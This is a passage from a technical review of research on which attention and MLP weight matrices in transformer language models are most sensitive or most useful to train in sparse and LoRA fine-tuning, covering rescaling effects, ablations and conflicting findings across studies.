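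In the first part, the V entries depend on the average of the attended tokens, and the Q and K entries depend on how widely those tokens are spread around it. With one-hot attention, both this spread and the third-order term in the second part are zero, so Q and K contribute nothing. If attention doesn't depend on the words, as is nearly true in a wide untrained model, sequences of similar words also reduce the Q and K contribution. When attention is spread widely across different tokens, the Q and K entries can dominate the first part.

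Ormaniec and colleagues then computed the Hessian of an untrained one-block GPT-2. The entries for Q were about two orders of magnitude smaller than those for V. When they removed the softmax, the two became largely similar in size, mostly because the entries for Q grew.

They suggest that the small token vectors at initialisation may explain the gap. In a related experiment, they varied the size of these vectors and found that the Hessian entries for V grew with the square of the size and those for Q with the fifth power. Normalising the vectors before the attention layer, as many models do, made these growth rates much more alike. The fifth power matches the second part of the Hessian, while the first part would have given a sixth power. The hundredfold gap is therefore a difference in the curvature of the loss and does not directly measure the sensitivity scores that TaLoS uses.

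Since this model had learned nothing, a gap between Q and V need not come from any task. Calibrating the same mask on a model with random weights would help show how much of the TaLoS pattern comes from the architecture. Cao and colleagues made this kind of comparison for learned masks.

### The key bias has no gradient at all

The key bias in the TaLoS mask for CLIP, which cannot affect the output, is a limiting case of these derivatives. It raises all of a token's scores by the same amount, and the effects of those scores add up to zero:

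$$\sum_j a_j (v_j - o) = o - o = 0.$$

The attention formula therefore implies that the gradient of the key bias is exactly zero on every input.

By contrast, a query bias $b$ adds $b \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$ to each score, an amount that varies from token to token. A value bias is added unchanged to the output, whatever the attention weights are, because those weights sum to one.

The derivation fails for models with rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their position. If the bias enters before the rotation, its contribution to the score varies with position, so it can change where the head attends.

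### Weights with low sensitivity can still be necessary

Fan's experiments on queries show the difference between sensitivity and necessity. *Q-First* proposes computing each query earlier than usual, so that one device can start the attention calculation while another is still running the MLP. Fan tested this in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, by computing almost every layer's queries from the residual stream as it was before the preceding MLP added its output. Fan left the keys and values unchanged.

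This moved the queries by 38% of their length but raised the loss by only 0.0746 bits per byte, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Unmodified models in the paper score about 0.7 to 1.3. Fan then retrained only the Q matrices, which hold 9.5% of the weights, and reduced the extra loss to 0.0142 compared with an unmodified model given the same training.

The model still works with fairly large errors in its queries, but it depends on the part that differs between tokens. When Fan replaced every query in a layer with that layer's average query, the loss rose by more than 0.8 bits per byte.

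Removing parts of the matrices gives a similar result. Any matrix is a sum of pieces that each act along one direction, and truncating it to rank $r$ keeps only the $r$ largest pieces. The stable rank is the sum of the squared sizes of all the pieces divided by the squared size of the largest, so a low value means that a few pieces account for much of the matrix's total size.

| Stable rank | Q | K | V |
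|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 350.7 | 258.9 | 257.6 |
| After training on 372 million tokens | 43.3 | 29.5 | 55.9 |
| Released Qwen3-0.6B | 47.6 | 44.1 | 145.5 |

The released model depends on many small components of Q and K beyond the roughly 48 directions that their low stable ranks suggest might be enough. Truncating both matrices to rank 48 raised the loss by 1.92 bits per byte, and truncating them to rank 512, half the model's width, still raised it by 0.15. Truncating V to rank 48 raised the loss more, by 4.62 bits per byte, as one might expect from its higher stable rank.

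Fan warns that some of these statistics already have striking values at random initialisation. For example, Q's stable rank starts well above those of K and V because Q is twice as wide in this model. A random 1,024 by 2,048 matrix has a stable rank of about 351, compared with about 256 for a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix.

The amount of training also matters. V's stable rank is about three times that of Q or K in the released model, but much closer to theirs in the model that Fan trained on 372 million tokens. A difference between projections in one model may therefore not appear in another with the same architecture.

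### Rescaling Q and K changes their gradients

Multiplying $W_Q$ by $c$ and dividing $W_K$ by $c$ is a reparameterisation, so it leaves every output unchanged, but it does change the gradients. Each weight in Q is now $c$ times larger, so a change of a given absolute size is $c$ times smaller relative to the weight and has $c$ times less effect. In symbols, with $W_Q' = cW_Q$ and $W_K' = W_K/c$,

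$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_Q'} = \frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_Q}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_K'} = c\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_K}.$$

V and O can be rescaled against each other in the same way. Take a head whose gradient norms, a measure of the overall size of each gradient, are 1, 1, 3 and 3:

| Gradient norm | Q | K | V | O | Q times K | V times O |
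|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Q multiplied by 10, K divided by 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| V multiplied by 100, O divided by 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 300 | 1 | 9 |

All three versions compute the same function. Q and K have the smallest gradients in the first version, while K has the largest in the second. V has the smallest in the third, so a mask that selects the least sensitive weights would tend to select weights from V. The product of the gradient norms is 1 for Q and K and 9 for V and O in all three versions. The Q-K pair therefore has smaller gradients than the V-O pair under each of these rescalings, but how Q or V ranks individually depends on the rescaling.

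Even the comparison between pairs can change if we include the normalisation step before attention. Many models multiply the normalised token vector by trainable gains before passing it to Q, K and V. Multiplying those gains by 10 and dividing Q, K and V by 10 leaves the function unchanged but makes the three matrices' gradients ten times larger. For the first row of the table, the product for Q and K becomes 10 × 10 = 100 and the product for V and O becomes 30 × 3 = 90, which reverses the order of the two pairs.

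### Any ranking is possible

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proved a general result for rankings of attention heads. Suppose we score a head by combining the gradients of Q and K. Let $a$ and $b$ be their squared norms. After rescaling by $c$, the head's score is

$$S(c) = \sqrt{\frac{a}{c^2} + b\,c^2}.$$

A suitable $c$ can raise this score to any value above its minimum. If both gradients are nonzero for every head and each head can be rescaled separately, we can rank the heads in any order without changing the function. For example, a head with gradient norms 1 and 1 has a score of about 1.4, while one with norms 3 and 3 has a score of about 4.2. Rescaling the first head by $c = 10$ raises its score to about 10 and ranks it above the second.

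The theorem covers models with rotary position encoding, because changing a vector's length does not affect how it is rotated. In grouped-query attention, all heads in a group must use the same scale, so the theorem applies to the order of the groups.

Kim showed the result on DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Scales between 0.159 and 4.53 exactly reversed the order of twelve heads without changing any prediction.

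Kim ran 66 tests on individual attention layers of fine-tuned text classifiers to see how often rescaling changes practical decisions. In each test, Kim rescaled the layer's twelve heads by factors from 0.125 to 10, checked that the predictions stayed the same, and compared the gradient rankings before and after. The median overlap between the top-three lists was one third, so in a typical test two of the three heads ranked most important changed.

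Kim then applied the rescaling to every layer and pruned the lowest-scoring 15% of heads across the whole model. In one version of the language model ELECTRA, the rankings from the original and rescaled weights differed on only four of the 22 heads to remove. The unpruned model's accuracy on film reviews was 95.18%. It fell to 50.92%, about the same as guessing, after pruning with the original weights' ranking, but only to 94.84% with the rescaled weights' ranking. This was the largest gap between the two rankings in 14 such tests. Since the released weights gave the worse ranking here, a model's original form isn't necessarily the right one for measuring importance.

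These experiments rank heads by gradient size, whereas TaLoS ranks individual weights by Fisher scores. Fisher scores are even more sensitive to scale, because squaring the gradient makes them change by a factor of $1/c^2$. Across scales from 0.125 to 10, the same Q weight's Fisher score could vary by a factor of 6,400.

### Released models are close to balance

Kim chose scales as large as 10 to test the rankings severely. Models do not normally have such uneven weights. In eight public text and image models, Kim measured how much each head would need to be rescaled to give its paired matrices equal norms. The factors were between 0.918 and 1.055 for Q and K, and between 0.837 and 1.077 for V and O.

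Applying these factors would raise any Fisher score by at most about 43%, whereas softmax can produce hundredfold or ten-thousandfold gaps. An odd choice of scale within each pair is therefore unlikely to explain a large difference between Q and V in models like these. The eight models did not include T5 or CLIP, so the TaLoS results need a separate check.

Fine-tuning does not seem to change the balance. When Kim fine-tuned DistilBERT for three passes through the training data, the summary measures of imbalance stayed the same to three decimal places. Theory gives a reason to expect this, since plain gradient descent with very small steps keeps the difference between the squared norms of two paired matrices constant. If the two norms start small and similar, they cannot drift far apart.

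Tools that compress models for faster use often deliberately rescale paired weights, and a mask calibrated after rescaling could differ from one calibrated before. Small imbalances can also change the outcome when scores are close. In 108 tests on DistilBERT with scales between 0.5 and 2, the lists of top three heads overlapped by 79% on average. Pruned RoBERTa models produced with scales in this range differed in accuracy by 17.89 percentage points on a paraphrase task, but by less than one point on film reviews.

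### Scores that do not depend on scale

Kim tested several ways to remove the dependence on scale:

- **Balancing** rescales each pair of matrices to equal norms before computing the gradients, so every rescaled version of a head ends up with the same weights.
- **Weight times gradient** multiplies the norm of each block of weights by the norm of its gradient. One grows by the factor $c$ and the other shrinks by it, so the product stays the same.
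- **Removing each head** and measuring the change in the model's output avoids gradients altogether, but requires a separate run for every head.

With each of the three, the top heads were the same before and after rescaling in all 66 layer tests. The first two do not cover more general changes that mix directions within a head. To handle those, Kim derived a score that depends only on the product of the two matrices and its gradient. This score gives one number for a whole pair, so it cannot show which individual weights matter.

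The same cancellation applies to a mask over single weights. Multiplying a weight by $c$ divides its Fisher score by $c^2$, so $\theta_j^2 F_{jj}$ stays the same. This product measures the effect of changing a weight by a given percentage instead of a given amount.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the mask's purpose. Suppose we multiply $W_Q$ by $c = 10$, divide $W_K$ by 10, and take one step of gradient descent. Q's contribution to the change in $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ becomes a hundred times smaller, and K's becomes a hundred times larger. The original and rescaled models compute the same function before the step, but the step changes them differently. Kim found that AdamW's steps also depend on the scale. Raw sensitivity can therefore be useful for choosing which weights to update, since the effect of training depends on their current scale. It is a poor basis for claims about where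 the model's function is located, because rescaling changes the sensitivity without changing the function.

A score that doesn't depend on scale can still be a poor guide to which heads to remove. Balancing makes two versions of a model lose the same heads, but Kim notes that removing those heads can harm accuracy.

### A model with no trained query matrix

Rescaling moves part of a computation between Q and K. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026) went much further in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, training language models with Q fixed to the identity matrix instead of learned. The identity matrix passes a vector through unchanged, so each head uses its own slice of the token's vector as the query.

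With a single head of full width, it is easy to see why nothing is lost. The scores depend only on $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, so we can replace Q with the identity and use $W_K W_Q^{\top}$ as the new key matrix. With several heads, Q can move into the token vectors instead. If $W_Q$ is invertible,

$$q = xW_Q = x', \qquad k = x'\,(W_Q^{-1}W_K), \qquad v = x'\,(W_Q^{-1}W_V).$$

Earlier parts of the network then have to supply $x' = xW_Q$ instead of $x$. Karbevski and Mijoski proved that this is possible in every layer at once for simplified transformers. These transformers have no normalisation, and either their only skip connections go around attention or all their layers share the same weights.

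Standard transformers do not meet these conditions, so Karbevski and Mijoski tested the idea by training GPT-style models from scratch on about 29.5 billion tokens of web text. After they adjusted the scaling of the attention scores, a 117-million-parameter model with Q fixed to the identity matched the validation loss of a standard 124-million-parameter model. Standard models of the smaller size did measurably worse. Giving the saved parameters to the MLPs produced the lowest loss. These models are small, and the researchers leave larger models and repeated runs with different random seeds to future work.

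In the 117-million-parameter model, an update mask could not select anything in Q, because Q has no trainable weights. The model still forms queries and uses them to decide where to attend, but the weights it learns for this are in K and in the layers that produce the token vectors. A model that has already trained with Q can still depend on it. In Qwen3-0.6B, the rest of the network had adapted to its particular Q matrices, and truncating them together with K did severe damage.

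## Evidence for query, value, output and MLP weights

TaLoS trains mostly Q and K weights because the pretrained model's output is least sensitive to them. Other researchers have found reasons to favour V, O or the MLP by measuring gradients or how far fine-tuning moved the weights, by removing part of what fine-tuning had added, or by comparing how well a model learned when only certain matrices could change.

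### Update sizes in a study of user memory

In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) trained language models to remember facts about 50 fictional users, each with a life story of about 3,000 characters. For each user, Deng trained separate LoRA adapters on Q, K, V and O in every layer of Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, and measured the size of each update by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

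The average norm was 0.668 for Q, 0.558 for O, 0.354 for V and 0.331 for K. Nine of the ten largest updates were to Q, all of them in layers 21 to 35. Deng concludes that the adapters mainly change which tokens the heads attend to, and have less effect on what those tokens contribute.

These norms are not adjusted for matrix size, and a matrix with more entries tends to have a larger norm even if each entry changes by the same amount. Qwen3-4B uses grouped-query attention, so K and V each produce only 1,024 numbers per token, compared with 4,096 for Q and 2,560 for O.

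We can estimate how large this effect should be. In the LoRA update $BA$, the matrix $B$ starts at zero and has $r \times d_{\text{out}}$ entries, where $r$ is the rank and $d_{\text{out}}$ is the number of outputs. Deng trained with AdamW, which tends to move all entries by similar distances. Suppose every entry of $B$ moves by about $b$, with no pattern in the signs, and $A$ stays close to its starting values. With the usual random start for $A$, the norm is then about

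$$\lVert BA \rVert_F \approx b\,\sqrt{\frac{r\,d_{\text{out}}}{3}}.$$

The norm should therefore grow with the square root of the number of outputs. Q has four times as many outputs as K, so its norm should be twice as large even if the task has no preference between them. Deng repeated the measurement on Llama-3.1-8B, where Q and O each have 4,096 outputs and K and V have 1,024:

| Norm of the update, relative to K | Q | K | V | O |
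|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, measured | 2.02 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3-4B, expected from the number of outputs | 2.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, measured | 1.99 | 1 | 1.04 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, expected from the number of outputs | 2.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The number of outputs accounts for nearly all the differences between projections, so the average norms give no good reason to think that the task favours Q. O catches up with Q in Llama because it has more outputs in that model, so there is no need for Deng's suggestion that Llama's heavier training on human feedback may have shifted the updates towards O.

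Differences in matrix size don't affect comparisons of Q between layers, because every Q matrix in a model is the same size. The largest Q update, in the last layer of Qwen3-4B, is 18% above the average for Q.

### Removing the Q updates

Deng also tested whether the Q updates in layers 21 to 35 affect the model's answers. Some test questions asked about facts in a person's life story. Others asked about things the story never mentioned, such as a peanut allergy. The correct answer to these was that the topic had not come up, but the adapted model often invented an answer.

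Deng switched off the Q adapters in those fifteen layers and left all the others in place. The share of correct answers on absent facts rose from 40.3% to 73.3%, while recall of real facts fell from 42.0% to 22.3%. Two comparisons show how specific this is:

| Adapters switched off | Change on absent facts (points) | Change on real facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Q, layers 21–35 | +33.0 | −19.7 |
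| V, layers 21–35 | +18.7 | −12.0 |
| Q, layers 5–19 | −3.0 | +2.0 |

The study's best evidence for Q comes from the later Q adapters, which clearly contribute to both recall and invention. Removing an equal number of earlier ones did almost nothing, so the effect does not come from damaging the adapters in general.

The comparison with V is less clear. At the same rank, a V adapter in Qwen3-4B has 54% as many parameters as a Q adapter. Removing the V adapters had 57% of the effect of removing the Q adapters on absent facts and 61% on real facts, so V matters about as much as Q relative to its adapter size. Deng also chose layers 21 to 35 because the Q updates were largest there, which favors Q. The test did not include K or O, and the MLPs had no adapters.

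### Sparse Matrix Tuning and the value projection

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SMT*, start from the opposite end to TaLoS and train the weights with the largest gradients. SMT stands for Sparse Matrix Tuning. It cuts each matrix into square blocks of 256 by 256 weights and works as follows:

1. Fine-tune for up to 100 steps, adding up the gradient of each weight.
2. Average the absolute values of these sums within each block.
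3. Select the blocks with the highest averages.
4. Continue fine-tuning with only the selected blocks free to change.

Selecting whole blocks makes training faster because the hardware can still work with dense pieces of a matrix. The update mask then has one entry per block.

He et al. applied SMT to LLaMA-7B, using about 170,000 training examples from eight commonsense reasoning tasks. They let SMT select blocks from the Q, K and V matrices, with a budget of 0.84% of the model's weights. Of the selected weights, 95.17% were in V. Every V matrix contained some of them, while 22 of the 32 Q matrices and 21 of the 32 K matrices stayed entirely frozen.

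Matrix size cannot explain this, because Q, K and V are equally large in LLaMA-7B. But the mask selects the parameters with the largest gradients, and softmax tends to make the gradients of Q and K small whatever the task. He and colleagues found that V's gradients were up to ten times larger in most layers. The 95% figure therefore largely reflects the same difference in gradient size that leads TaLoS, which selects the smallest gradients, to choose Q and K.

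The better evidence for V comes from training. He and colleagues gave the whole budget to one projection at a time and averaged accuracy over the eight tasks:

| Blocks available for training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| K only | 73.9 |
| Q only | 74.2 |
| V only | 78.5 |
| Q, K and V, chosen by SMT | 78.7 |

The paper gives an average of 75.3% for Q, but the eight task scores for Q average 74.2%. V scores at least three percentage points higher than either figure. Each row uses the same model, data and number of trainable weights, so this is a cleaner comparison of Q, K and V than the TaLoS experiments. With this budget, the V-only run trains about a tenth of the V weights.

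He and colleagues attribute V's advantage to its larger gradients, which they say produce larger updates. This explanation is incomplete, because they trained with a version of Adam, an optimiser that largely cancels differences in gradient size. An update to V may still change the output more than an update of the same size to Q or K. If so, a higher learning rate for Q and K could close some of the gap, and tuning the learning rate separately for each projection would show how much.

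The result also does not conflict with the use of Q and K in TaLoS. He et al. trained one model on all eight tasks together and measured how well it learned them, whereas TaLoS is meant for task vectors that will be added later. V could be better for learning a task, while Q and K could be better for making a change that doesn't affect other tasks.

### Removing LoRA adapters one projection at a time

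In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) measured how much each projection's adapter contributes to a fine-tuned model's predictions. They trained rank-8 adapters for Q, K and V in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on each of four datasets. One was Dolly, a general collection of instructions and answers, and the others covered Chinese instructions, English instructions and programming.

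In each layer, they removed the adapter from one projection, kept the other two, and recorded how the prediction changed. If $t^*$ is the token that the fully adapted model considers most likely, the score for component $c$ on input $x$ is

$$S_c(x) = \big|\,p_{\text{LoRA}}(t^* \mid x) - p_{\text{without } c}(t^* \mid x)\,\big|.$$

When the scores were averaged over inputs, V accounted for about 46% of the total, and Q and K for about 27% each. V's share stayed between 44.3% and 47.7% across the four datasets, so the order does not depend on one kind of text.

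Matrix size cannot explain V's lead here either. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 14 query heads but only two key heads and two value heads, so at equal rank, V's adapter has the same number of parameters as K's and 57% as many as Q's, yet it has a larger effect than Q's.

Another limitation is that the score counts any change in the probability of the model's most likely token, whether the change makes the answer better or worse. V's adapter might change the wording a lot while having little effect on whether the answer is correct. Deng's test counted correct answers instead.

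### Whether to add Q and K together

Zuo and colleagues compare V with Q and K separately, and V has the largest share of the three. But attention scores depend on Q and K only through their product, so it also makes sense to count them together. Their combined share is 54%, larger than V's 46%.

Simple addition is not quite right, however. Write $\Delta_Q$ and $\Delta_K$ for the two updates. Leaving aside the rotation that the model applies to queries and keys, the product after fine-tuning is

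$$(W_Q + \Delta_Q)(W_K + \Delta_K)^{\top} = W_Q W_K^{\top} + \Delta_Q W_K^{\top} + W_Q \Delta_K^{\top} + \Delta_Q \Delta_K^{\top}.$$

Removing Q's adapter takes away the second and fourth terms, and removing K's takes away the third and fourth, so adding the two effects counts the fourth term twice. This matters little when the updates are small. For example, if Q and K were single numbers equal to 1 and each update added 0.1, the product would rise from 1 to 1.21. Removing either update alone would lower it by 0.11, so the two effects would sum to 0.22, while removing both updates would lower it by 0.21.

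The absolute value in the score can cause a larger error. Suppose removing Q's adapter raises the probability of a token by 0.05 and removing K's lowers it by 0.05. The two scores add up to 0.10, yet removing both adapters might change nothing. If the updates reinforce each other, the sum could instead be too low. Measuring the pair's contribution requires removing both adapters in the same run.

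To test whether fine-tuning mostly changes where the model attends or what it passes on, Q and K combined should be compared with V and O combined. In the experiment by Zuo and colleagues, O had no adapter, so V alone represented the second pair. For deciding where to put a single adapter, the projections should be compared one by one. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, adapters on both Q and K have 2.75 times as many parameters as one on V, so V has the larger effect per parameter even if the true share of Q and K combined is 54%.

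Pairing the projections also makes Deng's norms easier to compare. In Qwen3-4B, Q has as many weights as O, and K has as many as V, so the Q and K pair is the same size as the V and O pair. Combining the average norms as the square root of the sum of their squares gives 0.75 for Q and K and 0.66 for V and O. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures are 0.73 and 0.74. By this measure, fine-tuning changed the two pairs by similar amounts.

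The SMT experiments also did not test pairs of projections. He and colleagues trained Q alone and K alone, but splitting the same budget between them would give a fairer comparison with V. Changes to Q and K can reinforce each other through the term $\Delta_Q \Delta_K^{\top}$, although this might not close a gap of more than three points.

### The output projection and mathematical reasoning

In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) propose that the attention output projection (O) is the most important part of a language model for reasoning, which they define as solving difficult problems through a long sequence of written steps. They compared Qwen2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on worked solutions from its reasoning model R1.

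The first measurement was the size of the weight changes. In the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions, O changed at least twice as much as any other type of matrix. This result is harder to dismiss than Deng's for Q. In these models, O and Q are the same size and the MLP matrices are several times larger, so matrix size should have favoured the MLP. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, O changed the most of the attention matrices and the second most overall.

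A large change need not produce the new ability, so Shao and Wu also transplanted weights. They took the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model and replaced one type of matrix in every layer with the version from the reasoning model, without further training. This is a restore mask that selects whole matrices. They tested the results on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems:

| Matrices taken from the reasoning model | Problems solved | Average length of answer (tokens) |
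|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2,421 |
| O | 6 | 5,418 |
| Q, K and V | 0 | 2,058 |
| MLP | 0 | 15,532 |
| All (the reasoning model itself) | 7 | 11,892 |

Transplanting O alone recovered four of the five extra problems that the reasoning model could solve, while transplanting the MLPs produced nonsense. The changes in O are therefore nearly sufficient for this model, but a difference of four problems is small, and the result did not carry over to larger models. In the 7-billion-parameter version, transplanting O made answers longer but not noticeably better. Shao and Wu suspect that the normalisation layers of the two models no longer match at that size, but transplanting those as well did not help.

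For the larger models, they therefore fine-tuned selected parts directly, using 1,000 worked solutions. Every run also trained the normalisation layers, the table that turns tokens into vectors and the final matrix that produces the predictions. Training did not converge without the last two. The results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct are below. MATH-500 is another set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions.

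| Parts trained | Parameters trained (billions) | AIME (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.7 | 83.6 | 48.5 |
| Token table and final matrix | 1.5 | 20.0 | 75.6 | 44.4 |
| The same, plus O | 3.2 | 36.7 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| The same, plus Q, K, V and O | 5.6 | 30.0 | 88.6 | 52.5 |
| Everything | 32.8 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 59.1 |

Adding O gives most of the benefit of full fine-tuning on the two mathematics tests, but a smaller share on the science questions. Adding Q, K and V brings little more. The 14-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern. These results are good evidence that training O is sufficient for this kind of reasoning.

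The comparison doesn't show that O is better than the alternatives, because it has no run that adds only Q, only V or an equal number of MLP weights. Panda and colleagues' random masks kept most of the benefit of fine-tuning, so the number of parameters in O, 1.7 billion, might explain much of its success. A run with the same number of randomly chosen weights would help to separate the effect of choosing O from the effect of parameter count.

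### Disabling whole projections

Shao and Wu also tested which matrices the model needs for ordinary conversation. In layers 5 to 30 of Qwen2.5-32B, they set all the parameters of one projection at a time to zero and looked at the answers. The model produced nonsense when Q, K or any one of the three MLP projections was zeroed, but it still wrote meaningful sentences that fitted the conversation when V or O was. They conclude that Q, K and the MLP are important for conversation, while V and O are much less so.

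The attention formula suggests a different reading. Setting V to zero makes every value vector zero, so the attention layer adds nothing to the residual stream. Setting O to zero has the same result, which makes the two runs the same experiment. Both remove the contribution of 26 attention layers, and nothing that Q and K compute in those layers can reach the output. The model still held a conversation, so it did not need Q and K there.

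Setting Q or K to zero, by contrast, makes every attention score zero, so softmax gives equal weight to all the tokens that a token can attend to. The layer then adds an unweighted average of their values to the residual stream, instead of the selected information that later layers normally use. The test therefore shows that a wrong attention pattern can do more harm than no attention output, but it does not measure how much Q and K contribute compared with V and O.

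Fan replaced each query with the layer's average query, which has a similar weakness because the layer still outputs a misdirected mixture. A fairer test of necessity would replace the attention weights with typical ones from other texts and the value vectors with typical value vectors, so that both interventions keep the layer's output within its normal range. The conversation results are also informal, because Shao and Wu judged example answers and did not compute a score over many conversations.

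### LoRI masks and the MLP

The three studies that adapted or selected only attention weights could not show whether the MLP matters more. Zhang and colleagues calibrated LoRI across both attention and MLP projections, so their results allow a comparison. At 90% sparsity on GSM8K, the mask for Llama-3-8B kept a larger share of the MLP entries than of the attention entries. The researchers take this as a sign that the MLP is more critical for adaptation.

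The figures are shares within each type of matrix, so the MLP's larger size does not explain them. The model-wide threshold also gave better results, which suggests that the uneven distribution reflects something useful for training.

But the mask selects entries by how much they changed during calibration, which depends partly on the optimiser. To show that the MLP changes produce the gain on GSM8K, one would have to remove them, or train the MLP adapters and the attention adapters in separate runs with equal budgets. The pattern also comes from only one model and one mathematics dataset.

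### A single down projection with a very large gradient

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, ask where to put a single LoRA adapter if one can afford only one. They scored each of the 252 attention and MLP projections in Qwen3-8B by the gradient that an adapter there would receive at the start of training. Let $G_i$ be the gradient of the full weight matrix on example $i$, $d_{\text{in}}$ the number of inputs to the matrix and $s$ a fixed scaling factor. For an adapter of rank $r$, the expected score is

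$$\text{PAGE} = \frac{s^2 r}{3\,d_{\text{in}}} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert G_i \rVert_F^2.$$

PAGE stands for projected adapter gradient energy. The last part is the empirical Fisher information, summed over all weights in the matrix. The division by $d_{\text{in}}$ comes from the random starting values of $A$, which are smaller when the matrix has more inputs.

The MLP down projection in layer 6 accounted for 14.7% to 18.2% of the total score over all 252 projections, whereas an even spread would give each projection 0.4%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest down projection score was in layer 1. Each model's highest-scoring matrix was the same for all four fine-tuning datasets and throughout training.

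This stability weakens the case that the score locates parameters specific to a task. The matrix ranked first before fine-tuning began, for mathematics, programming and general instructions alike. Zhang, He and colleagues describe this as a structural property of the pretrained model. They trace it to a few very large entries in the input, together with a large error signal in the early layers.

The reason large inputs matter is that, for a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of its input $x$ and the error signal $\delta$ at its output:

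$$G = x^{\top}\delta, \qquad \lVert G \rVert_F^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2\,\lVert \delta \rVert^2.$$

An input with 100 entries of size 1 has $\lVert x \rVert^2 = 100$. If one entry grows to 50, $\lVert x \rVert^2$ rises to 2,599 and the matrix's score becomes about 26 times higher, although the other 99 entries are unchanged.

The scores are also less concentrated than the single peak suggests. The layer 6 matrix had 73% to 79% of the score of all the down projections, but the down projections together had only about a fifth to a quarter of the total. Most of the total came from the many smaller scores of the attention, up and gate projections.

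Training provides better evidence. Zhang, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general instructions with one adapter on the dominant matrix. The model averaged 61.8 over six benchmarks, compared with 58.2 when LoRA adapters were spread across the model, although the single adapter had only 0.7% as many trainable parameters. Both figures are averages over three training runs. The single adapter also did better on average in Qwen3-8B.

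This comparison varies both the location and the number of adapters. Several of the benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning that the model had before fine-tuning, and a single small adapter may score higher partly because it disturbs those abilities less. The comparison shows that adapting one down projection can be enough, but the gain over ordinary LoRA does not by itself show that this matrix is the best location.

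### MLP and attention with equal budgets

He and colleagues compared the MLP with attention (Q, K and V) by splitting a fixed budget of 0.84% of LLaMA-7B's weights between them in different proportions. Average accuracy on the commonsense tasks was 76.7% with the whole budget in the MLP, 77.3% with half in attention, 77.8% with three-quarters in attention, and 78.7% with all of it in attention. They conclude that attention is the more efficient place to train, and present this as a challenge to earlier work that locates a model's knowledge mainly in the MLP.

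The steady rise makes the two-point difference more convincing than a single pair of runs would. But the weights that are good to train are not necessarily the ones where the pretrained model stores its knowledge, as the fact-editing results of Hase and colleagues showed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence for or against the earlier claim.

Other groups have reached the opposite conclusion about training. Zhang, He and colleagues review work by Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2026), who found that adapters on the MLP alone can perform as well as adapters placed more broadly, and that the up projection is particularly effective. Kunz (2025) found that adapters on only the MLP can outperform adapters on only attention. These studies used LoRA, whereas He and colleagues trained selected blocks of the original weights.

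Zuo and colleagues put adapters only on Q, K and V, so fine-tuning did not change any MLP weights. When they interfered with the output of one MLP or attention layer at a time, the MLP still accounted for 58.4% of the total effect, because the MLPs were passing on changes that began in attention.

In a follow-up experiment, they replaced a layer's output with its output when all adapters are switched off. The MLP share was then 62% to 64% on three datasets, compared with 56% to 60% in a reference measurement without LoRA. Most of the MLP's lead was therefore present without fine-tuning. The lead reflects how much predictions depend on MLP outputs, and is no reason to expect that training MLP weights would work better.

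### Where the findings agree and disagree

| Study | What it measures | Task | Matrices favoured | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng, norms | Size of LoRA updates | Facts about fictional users | Q, then O | Q and O have more outputs than K and V |
| Deng, removal | Correct answers after removing adapters | The same | Q over V | Layers chosen for their large Q updates; larger Q adapters |
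| He and colleagues, mask | Size of gradients | Commonsense reasoning | V over Q and K | Softmax shrinks Q and K gradients |
| He and colleagues, training | Accuracy with equal budgets | The same | V over Q and K; attention over MLP | Q and K never trained as a pair; learning rates may suit V |
| Zuo and colleagues | Change in prediction after removing one adapter | Instructions and programming | V over Q or K alone | Q and K never removed together |
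| Shao and Wu | Weight changes, transplants and partial training | Mathematical and scientific reasoning | O | No equal-sized alternative to O; transplant fails in larger models |
| Zhang and colleagues (LoRI) | Movement of LoRA entries in a trial run | School mathematics | MLP | Movement depends on the optimiser |
| Zhang, He and colleagues | Gradient available to an adapter | Four fine-tuning datasets | One MLP down projection | Very large inputs to that matrix, whatever the task |

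Several of these disagreements arise because the studies measure different things. The gradient studies are consistent with each other. Q and K tend to have small gradients, V has larger ones, and one early down projection can have an exceptionally large one. A method therefore selects Q and K if it looks for the smallest gradients, and V if it looks for the largest. LoRI's preference for the MLP is compatible with He and colleagues' better results from training attention, because weights that change a lot under one method may not be the best to train under another.

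When adjusted for the number of outputs, the changes Deng's adapters made to Q, K and V were nearly equal, with V very slightly ahead in both models. This also resolves the apparent conflict over the size of LoRA updates.

Results still conflict on which LoRA update matters more when removed: Deng found a larger effect for Q than for V, and Zuo and colleagues found the opposite. Deng removed rank-128 adapters from fifteen layers together, in a model that had memorised facts about one person. Zuo and colleagues removed rank-8 adapters from one layer at a time, in models trained on broad sets of instructions. The two experiments also scored the effects differently, and any of these differences could explain the opposite results.

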